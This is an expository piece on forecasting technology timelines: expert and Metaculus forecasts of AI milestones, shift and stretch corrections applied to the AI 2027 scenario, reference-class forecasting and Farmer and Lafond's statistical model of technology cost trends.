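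Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their lead times looked similar to those of the others. That is a reason to distrust anyone who says "twenty years" without an argument, but it doesn't show that the later predictions will fail too. The predictors also weren't independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012.

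### Two panels and the same milestones

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions at the same time. In 2016 Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 researchers replied. She repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with a mostly new group. The blogger Scott Alexander graded both panels' forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. The table gives the year by which each panel's median answer put the chance of success at 50%.

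| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Arrived, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
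| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |

The 2016 panel's predictions looked very good. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the panel's median date and six that came later or were overdue. The only result outside the panel's 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

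By June 2023, nine of the 2022 panel's 32 milestones had arrived early. None were late, but none could have been, because none of the panel's median dates had passed. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, which is better evidence that its forecasts were poor. If the panel were well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to arrive that early.

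Even those eight cases reflect less badly on the panel than they first appear to. Some of the milestones had been met before the survey without the respondents noticing. ChatGPT met another five about three months after the survey, when the panel's median answers had been between four and ten years. Failing to foresee one product therefore counted as five errors, much as Kurzweil's mistake about virtual contact counted more than once. Alexander also graded inconsistently, marking speech transcription as achieved for one panel and as not achieved for the other.

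One explanation is that the respondents weren't really estimating dates. The predicted year for the median milestone moved three years later between the surveys, although six years had passed and AI had improved a great deal. Alexander suspects that people use "about six years" to mean "hard, but not impossible", whatever year it is. That habit happened to give good answers in 2016, but by 2022 many moderately hard tasks were only months away, so the predicted dates were too late.

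The long-range forecasts also look too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, more than any student had. If we accept the company's grading, the 2016 panel's forecast was about 26 years too late and the 2022 panel's was about two years too late.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 researchers. They gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do several tasks by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model, both without help. AI coding agents already do much of this kind of work in 2026, so those two forecasts look rather cautious.

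### Did specialist forecasters do better?

AI researchers are not trained forecasters. A useful comparison is the website Metaculus, where volunteers answer questions about the future and earn points for accuracy. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but the advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. Those questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have known less about the subject.

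The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey, from April and May 2026. The institute has concluded that its median expert underestimates progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026, but AI reached 33% on one set of problems. Problem sets differ in difficulty, so the exact size of the error is uncertain, but the forecast was clearly too low.

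### Why tests fall early and jobs late

Forecasters can be too pessimistic about benchmarks, while many predictions about robotaxis and automated work were too optimistic. I think the main reason is that different things have to happen for each kind of forecast to come true.

A benchmark is a fixed target that a computer can often grade, so developers can try thousands of approaches with little effort and train on similar problems. The milestone counts as reached the first time any system passes. A forecaster who pictures one laboratory making steady progress will underestimate what many well-funded competitors can do.

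By Alexander's grading, AI could write a school essay on schedule, but the telephone banking milestone was overdue. That may be because a bank needs AI to handle angry customers, bad lines and fraud every day at an acceptable cost, and must also connect the system to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. His table includes few practical jobs, though, so the evidence for the pattern comes more from self-driving cars and the slow adoption of earlier technologies.

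The surveys deliberately exclude adoption. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A reader who takes the dates as forecasts of when machines will do most work will expect that change too early, even if the researchers are right about feasibility.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. It gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to. For comparison, the post estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

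### Moving dates for general AI

The broadest question in Grace's surveys concerns high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table also shows answers about full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

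| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years ahead | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In the eight years between the first survey and the fourth, the median date moved 19 years closer, so the researchers were not simply repeating the same number of years. Experts questioned in 2012 and 2013 had already given similar dates, putting an even chance at around 2040 to 2050, as Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

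The last column casts serious doubt on these medians. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2024 respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years later than the automation of all tasks. People who had thought the question through would not give such different answers to two versions of it. The wording probably matters so much because most respondents build image classifiers or robot arms and haven't worked out when they think all human work could be automated.

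The sample may be biased too, though it is hard to say which way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. Only about 10% of those invited replied.

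Metaculus dates have swung more. Alexander describes Metaculus's easier question on general AI, which requires one system to pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. The median forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose, and then fell sharply in April 2022. A Google paper on a larger model probably triggered the last drop, although some forecasters said the paper only confirmed what they already expected.

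In late July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 as the date for "weakly general AI", later than the date it listed in August 2025. Even if AI progressed as expected, the median forecast should move later if forecasters had given the event some chance of happening during that year and it didn't. The date may also depend on whether anyone bothers to run one system through all the required tests, as one leading Metaculus forecaster has complained.

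Forecasts also change for reasons other than AI progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a model of when someone could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and it gave a median of 2052. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her, but also because she had corrected some of her model's inputs and lowered the threshold for what counted as transformative AI.

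The moving median shows that forecasters have changed their minds, but nobody knows yet whether they were right to, because that depends on when high-level machine intelligence arrives. If it arrives in 2042, the 2016 panel's median will have been 19 years too late. If it arrives in 2061, that median will have been correct and the 2024 panel's will have been 19 years too early.

People may not even agree on when artificial general intelligence has arrived. In October 2026, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews said that it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll is small and may not be representative, but it defined such intelligence as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and people can disagree about whether a system meets that definition.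 The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter test, asking when most of its panellists will agree that such a system exists. The panel's median answer was an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the proven forecasters' was 2047.

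## How a missed timeline can be corrected

When a predicted date passes without the technology arriving, the forecaster needs a new date. One simple correction is a shift, which adds the same number of years to every date on the timeline. Another is a stretch, which multiplies every lead time by the same factor. The two correct different mistakes, and even when they give the same date for the next milestone, their dates for a distant one can differ by more than a decade.

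### Shifts and stretches

Call the day of the prediction t0, the predicted date T and the corrected date T'. A shift of d years gives

T' = T + d

and a stretch gives

T' = t0 + k(T − t0)

where k is the stretch factor. Its inverse, 1/k, is the pace. If everything takes twice as long as predicted, k is 2 and the pace is 50%. A negative d, or a k below 1, makes the dates earlier.

Both corrections follow from the formula for the time to reach a target, D × log2(target / present level), where D is the doubling time. Suppose the forecaster knew the present level and the target but assumed a doubling time of D when it is really D'. The number of doublings stays the same, but each takes k = D'/D times as long, so the correction is to stretch the whole lead time by a factor of k.

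Now suppose the doubling time was right but the target is f times higher than the forecaster thought. The technology needs log2 f extra doublings, so

d = D × log2 f

The result is the same if the target was right and the present level is f times lower than the forecaster believed. The number of extra doublings is fixed, so they delay near and distant milestones equally. If the forecaster also got the doubling time wrong, the corrected lead time is the original multiplied by D'/D, plus D' × log2 f.

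For example, a forecaster in 2020 thinks a technology's performance doubles every two years and that a useful product needs 32 times the present performance. That takes five doublings, so the forecaster predicts 2030, but the product arrives in 2034. Perhaps performance in 2020 was only a quarter of what the forecaster believed, which adds two doublings, or four years. Or perhaps each doubling takes 2.8 years, so five take 14 years and k is 1.4. Both explanations fit the 2034 arrival, but they give different dates for later advances.

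| Improvement needed, as first forecast | Original date | Shifted by 4 years | Stretched by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 2030 | 2034 | 2034 |
| 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 2040 | 2044 | 2048 |
| 1 million times (20 doublings) | 2060 | 2064 | 2076 |

A forecaster can't determine from one late arrival whether to shift later dates by a fixed number of years or stretch the whole timeline. The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted ten years ahead arrived three years late, which fits either a three-year shift or a stretch by a factor of 1.3. For his 2099 predictions, the shift gives 2102 and the stretch gives 2129. A second arrival on the same trend would help the forecaster choose, as would measuring the present level and the doubling time directly. Neither correction helps if the trend has flattened or if the milestone depends on something the trend doesn't measure.

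### Predictions that are still open

Long delays are the hardest to include in an estimate of k, the actual time divided by the predicted time, because many of them haven't ended. Suppose a company said in 2017 that it would sell a self-driving car by 2021, and in 2026 nobody can buy one. The company predicted four years and nine have passed, so k is greater than 9/4, or 2.25. It could turn out to be 2.3 or 10, or the car may never go on sale.

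A reviewer might drop such cases because they have no arrival date. This makes k too small, since the predictions that remain are the ones that came true soonest. Recording the car as 2.25 also makes k too small, because the delay is still growing.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case for as long as they have observed it. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. In an invented example with eight predictions, four came true, with stretch factors of 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. The other four are still open, at 1.1, 1.6, 2.25 and 2.25 times their lead times.

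| Stretch factor | Predictions open until then | Came true | Estimated share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 1.25 | 6 | 1 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 73% × 4/5 = 58% |
| 2.0 | 3 | 1 | 58% × 2/3 = 39% |

The number of open predictions drops from eight to six between the first two rows because one came true and another has only reached 1.1, which is too recent to be evidence about 1.25. The unmet share falls below half at 2.0, so the median stretch factor is 2. The four predictions that came true average only 1.4, so ignoring the open cases would make the corrected date for a ten-year prediction nearly six years earlier.

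The method assumes that an open prediction has the same prospects as others that have been open equally long. This is doubtful for technology because some predicted inventions may be impossible. If some are, the share of predictions that remain unmet will level off above zero, and no value of k will give the impossible ones a correct date.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

A forecaster can sometimes estimate the pace of progress before a milestone arrives. If the prediction included intermediate levels, such as a test score for each year, the forecaster can compare those with the actual levels.

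The best-documented attempt to correct a missed timeline concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI fully automates programming at a leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes far more capable than people at everything by the end of that year.

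*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario, about six months after the scenario's publication. If that month was a one-off delay, the predicted automation of programming moves from January to February 2027. If progress is consistently slower, with five months of predicted progress taking six, k is 1.2 and the date moves to May.

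The group's own first review was harsher. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
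| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72%, about a fifth of the predicted 13-point improvement. Revenue was ahead of schedule. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the forecast used. The 104% figure compares progress with a central forecast from the group's model, and the 66% figure compares it with the group's published curve, which contained an error.

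The average also depends on how the graders calculate it. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and the graders didn't want one subject to count for so much. Their reason is sensible, since computing power is an input to AI development and the scenario is mainly about the results.

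In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and used 75% to work out a new date. Some of the increase may not reflect faster progress, because the graders had by then removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the poor SWE-bench result. The remaining measures still included public interest in AI, which was the scenario's biggest error according to the update. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates, and one of the forecasters agreed in the discussion below the update that it perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace, since public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves.

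### The arithmetic behind the new dates

The AI Futures Project turns a pace of 75% into a date with a single sum:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

The stretch formula uses the start of April 2025 (2025.25), when the scenario came out, and the start of 2027, the original date for automated programming. It gives a new date of the beginning of August 2027, which the group calls mid-2027. The same calculation gives a date for each pace of progress the group has considered.

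| Pace | Programming automated | AI far beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | Start of 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The 65% row matches the group's February range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Using 90% instead of 60% changes the date of the nearer milestone by a year and the later one by a year and a half.

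The corrected date also depends on the starting date. If the starting date is s years earlier, the corrected date is (k − 1) × s years later. At 75% of the predicted pace, k is 1.33, so starting in January 2025 instead of April adds only a month. If k is 2.25, starting one year earlier adds 15 months.

A worse mistake is to extend only the time remaining after the day of the grading. In mid-August 2026, the original date was four and a half months away. Multiplying that interval by 1.33 gives mid-February 2027, almost six months earlier than the correct calculation gives, because it leaves out the delay that had already built up.

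The original date is uncertain too. The group's reference forecast puts a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and describes this coder as somewhat stronger than the "automated coder" in the August calculation. Starting from March would move the corrected date to around the end of October.

### Where a stretch fits badly

Part of the AI 2027 delay was a shift. The scenario overestimated uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up its users' work, for early 2025. A trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, later found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

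The AI Futures Project told readers that its uplift estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had clearly grown during the year, but from a lower level than first estimated. One of the forecasters made the same point in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, attributing an especially low uplift score of 17% mostly to the change in the estimated level, not to slower growth.

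A simple model from the August update assumes that the uplift from AI, minus 1, doubles at a fixed interval. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. He and his colleagues define the automated coder as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. On these estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

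If the uplift in August 2026 was 1.5, the quantity was 0.5 instead of 1 and needs one more doubling. That moves the date five months later, to October 2028, and delays every later milestone on the same trend equally. If that uplift estimate was right but the doubling time is 3.6 months, as the group calculated from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, the lead time shrinks by 28% and the date becomes November 2027. An error in the doubling time therefore shifts the date more when the target is further away.

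Stretching the timeline also assumes that the pace stays the same. In February the group expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, so it moved its range from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published the scenario, but that their medians were somewhat later. They already thought the milestones were more likely to come after the scenario's dates than before them, so progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace is weak evidence that their overall forecast was too early.

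### Ahead of schedule by November

In November 2026 the forecasters concluded that part of the scenario was running ahead of schedule. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI sped up the company's work. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

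Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now think AI that can replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Lifland's median estimate had been about 2030.

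This estimate covered only one quantity, and it is a poor guide to the pace of the whole scenario. Nineteen months after publication, AI's effect on research had reached the level the scenario gave for month 24, a pace of 126%. At that pace, the stretch formula would put automated programming in August 2026, but in that month the forecasters were still predicting it for 2027 or later. If METR is right, the rate of progress probably rose during 2026, so no single value of k fits the months both before and after the rise.

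The evidence for the acceleration is also hard to check. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report because it was confidential, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites internal OpenAI figures on the length of real work tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies, so AI may be behind the scenario at ordinary work even if research at one company is ahead of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

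### Using the record of similar projects

Forecasters can also estimate k before their project is late, by looking at how long similar projects took. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take even when they know similar plans overran. They recommended starting forecasts from the results of comparable cases.

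Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the planning fallacy in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, a stretch factor of 1.6. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

Kahneman had made the same mistake. He was on a team in Israel writing a school course on judgement and decision-making, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew about curriculum projects how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had given the same optimistic guess as everyone else a few minutes earlier, although he knew how those teams had done.

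Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner picks a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated these additions, known as optimism uplifts, for the British transport ministry as percentages of the estimated cost.

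| Type of project | Projects studied | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The right uplift depends on how serious a mistake would be. A ministry with many railway projects could add 40% to each estimate and expect about half the projects to stay within the new figure. A ministry that must avoid an overrun on a particular railway should add 57% or more.

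An uplift for time is a stretch factor written as a percentage. The British Treasury has recommended adding up to 4% to the estimated time for standard buildings and up to 54% for projects that develop new equipment or systems. A 54% uplift is a k of 1.54, which is a useful starting point for a technology that engineers already know how to make. It is probably too low for one that still needs an invention, because a reference class of completed projects leaves out those that failed.

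The choice of class can also change the estimate. The estimated time for a new kind of power station to spread is 32 years if it is based on the median of all thirteen technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, but 43 years if it is based only on the four that generate electricity. The narrower class is more relevant, but four cases is a very small sample.

Flyvbjerg also argued that many project promoters underestimate costs on purpose to win approval. If they know that a reviewer will add 40%, they can lower their first estimate, and 40% will then be too small a correction. Technology companies that announce early dates to attract investors could likewise announce even earlier ones if they expect a correction.

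### When past delay predicts future delay

A past delay helps predict the next one well if its cause is still there. A forecaster who assumed too short a doubling time will keep predicting dates that are too early until the assumption changes, and a company that gains from announcing early dates will probably announce more of them. A factory fire or a one-year gap in funding is a reason to shift the remaining dates once, but it is little help in predicting how long the next project will take.

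Even a lasting cause of delay is hard to measure from a few predictions. If delays typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, the natural logarithm of k has a standard deviation of about 0.69. When k is estimated from n independent predictions, the uncertainty in its logarithm is inversely proportional to the square root of n. The table shows the range for an estimate of k = 1.5.

| Independent predictions | 95% range for the typical k |
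|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 to 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.3 to 1.7 |

With five or ten cases, the reviewer can't tell whether the forecaster is biased. About thirty are enough to say that the predictions tend to be late and roughly by how much.

Those thirty predictions have to be independent, and technology predictions rarely are. If the errors in n predictions have a correlation of r, the predictions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The eighteen executives who promised self-driving cars were mostly relying on the same advances. With a correlation of 0.5, their predictions would carry about as much information as two independent ones. Brooks also counted all eighteen as unmet, so they provide only minimum values for k.

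Even a perfect estimate of k would correct only the average error, not the spread of individual outcomes, so any single date would still be very uncertain. If k is known to be 1.5, a ten-year prediction becomes a fifteen-year one, but with the same spread the technology could arrive anywhere from 4 to 58 years after the prediction.

A correction factor that is right for one group of forecasters can be wrong for another in the same field. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Events that the heads of AI companies said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen, a k of 1 to 3. AI experts and the forecasters with the best records on world events expected slower progress than occurred, so their k was below 1. Stretching everyone's dates would have improved the executives'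 forecasts but made the other groups' forecasts worse.

The error can also change direction from one year to the next. Forecasters overestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks in 2025, although Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of this. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete half the time. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low, and lowering it to correct for the 2025 overestimates would have made it less accurate.

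Kokotajlo's earlier record shows the risk of applying a correction factor from one set of predictions to the next. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. For both events, k is about 0.4. Applying that to AI 2027 would have put fully automated programming at the end of 2025. Two cases are far too few to justify doing so, and the chip restrictions were a political decision that had little to do with how fast programming software improves.

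Some parts of a forecast can be much more accurate than others. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted a review of Cotra's 2020 model, which was based on computing power. Cotra's estimates of company spending and computing per dollar were close, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the review put the real figure at 200%.

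An improvement of 30% a year is 0.38 doublings, while 200% is a tripling, or 1.58 doublings. If, for illustration, spending and cheaper hardware together add one doubling a year, the total rises from 1.38 doublings a year to 2.58, so reaching the same target takes 53% of the time. This factor corrects the model's final date if all these rates continue, but applying it to her forecasts of spending or hardware prices would make the parts she got right wrong.

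## How steady exponential trends have been across technologies

A forecaster who corrects a late timeline usually still assumes that the technology will improve at a constant rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested that assumption on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. They forecast each technology's later costs from many different starting years, using only the earlier costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Costs mostly kept falling at about their old average rate. Errors grew as the forecasts extended further ahead, but regularly enough that a forecaster can calculate how wide a range to put around a date.

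### Temporary errors and lasting shocks

The usual way to extend a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past costs. The cost in year t is then

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost and μ is its average yearly change, which is negative when the cost falls. The last term, e(t), is the distance from the line in that year. These errors are temporary, so if the cost is unusually high one year, the forecaster expects it to return to the line the next.

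Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, the cost changes by an average step μ plus a random shock n(t). The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures their typical size. The effects of the shocks persist, so the cost in ten years will include the sum of ten shocks.

Suppose solar panels get about 10% cheaper each year, and a shortage leaves them 20% more expensive than expected. A forecaster using a fitted line assumes the price will fall back to the line, so the later dates don't change. If the forecaster uses a random walk instead, the forecast starts again from the higher price. The 20% rise cancels about 1.8 years of progress, and every later date moves back by that much. In this model, a new shock shifts the timeline slightly every year.

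How certain a distant forecast can be also depends on whether shocks to costs fade or accumulate. If costs always return to a known trend line, a twenty-year forecast is as accurate as a one-year forecast. If shocks accumulate, the twenty-year forecast is less accurate, even when the forecaster knows the average rate of change exactly.

Most of the cost records were too short for standard statistical tests to show which model was right. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because it gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

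### The error formula

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in cost and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. The forecast is the latest cost plus τ average steps. Its average squared error, on the logarithmic scale, is K² × A, where

A = τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, each of which adds K² to the squared error. The second term comes from misjudging the average step. An average of m yearly changes has a squared error of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year for τ years, which multiplies the squared error by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

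For transistors, μ was −0.50, a fall of 39% a year, and K was 0.24. Farmer and Lafond had 37 yearly changes, so a ten-year forecast works out as follows:

- The median forecast is a fall of e^(0.50 × 10), or about 148-fold.
- A is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7.
- The standard error is 0.24 × √12.7, or about 0.86, which is a factor of 2.35 in the cost.
- At 0.50 a year, 0.86 is about 1.7 years of progress.

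About two times in three, the cost should fall by a factor of between 63 and 350, and a date based on the trend should be right to within 1.7 years. Knowing the average rate perfectly would only reduce the error in the date to 1.5 years, because most of it comes from future shocks. With just five yearly changes as data, A rises to 30 and the standard error in the date rises to 2.6 years.

The forecaster also has to estimate K. Measured against the estimated K, the average squared error is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times A. This factor adds 6% to the average with 37 changes and doubles it with five.

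### What 6,391 hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

They tested the other 53 with 6,391 hindcasts, which are forecasts of known outcomes that use only earlier data. From each possible year, they used the average rate of the last five yearly changes to forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. Hindcasts are a tougher test than checking how well a curve fits old data, since a forecaster can nearly always find some curve that fits. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, list this overfitting among the common faults of energy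 forecasts.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, all the way to 20 years. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been if the shocks were independent. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying part of each year's shock over into the next:

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v(t) is a new random shock and θ is the share of it that returns a year later. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well, but were a little too small for forecasts one and two years ahead.

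Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it best matched the errors, so it should get their overall size right. The stronger evidence is that this one value worked for nearly all of the 20 lead times. Their separate estimates of θ for each technology averaged only 0.25, which fitted the errors worse. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact of the records, many of which are yearly averages. Averaging a price that wanders during the year makes consecutive changes look related.

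Correlated shocks widen the range around any forecast date. With θ at 0.63, the error in the ten-year transistor forecast rises from 1.7 years to 2.3, or from 2.6 to 3.4 if the forecaster has only five changes to work from.

The best evidence that the rates were steady came from forecasts made with different amounts of past data. If a technology's rate drifted over time, forecasts based only on recent data would be more accurate than those that included older data. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the errors shrank as the window grew, roughly as they would if the rates were constant.

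Solar panel prices have fallen at an uneven rate, so a forecast depends on which years it extrapolates from. According to Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), which gives prices in 2021 dollars, a panel cost $4.76 a watt in 2003 and $4.15 in 2008. Extending that five-year trend would have predicted $3.63 for 2013, five times the actual price of $0.73. Extending the much faster decline of 2008–2013 would have predicted about $0.05 for 2021, when the price was $0.27. Using the average rate of decline over 33 years gives $0.33.

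Farmer and Lafond found that hindcasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant tendency to be too high or too low, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

### Halving times from ten months to 35 years

The average rates differed enormously. The table converts some of them into halving times. The last column gives the standard error in the date of a ten-year forecast that uses all the data and assumes independent shocks.

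| Technology | Yearly change in log cost (μ) | Halving time | Shock size (K) | Error in a ten-year date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 | 4 years |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.32 | 2 years |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.24 | 2 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.38 | 3 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 7 years | 0.15 | 5 years |
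| Cars, US | −0.08 | 9 years | 0.05 | 2 years |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 12 years | 0.09 | 6 years |
| Milk, US | −0.02 | 35 years | 0.02 | 3 years |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 35 years | 0.08 | 14 years |

The slowest halving times are approximate because Farmer and Lafond round the rates to two decimal places. A rate listed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which puts the halving time between 28 and 46 years.

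Technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks. The best straight-line fit was

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of improvement)

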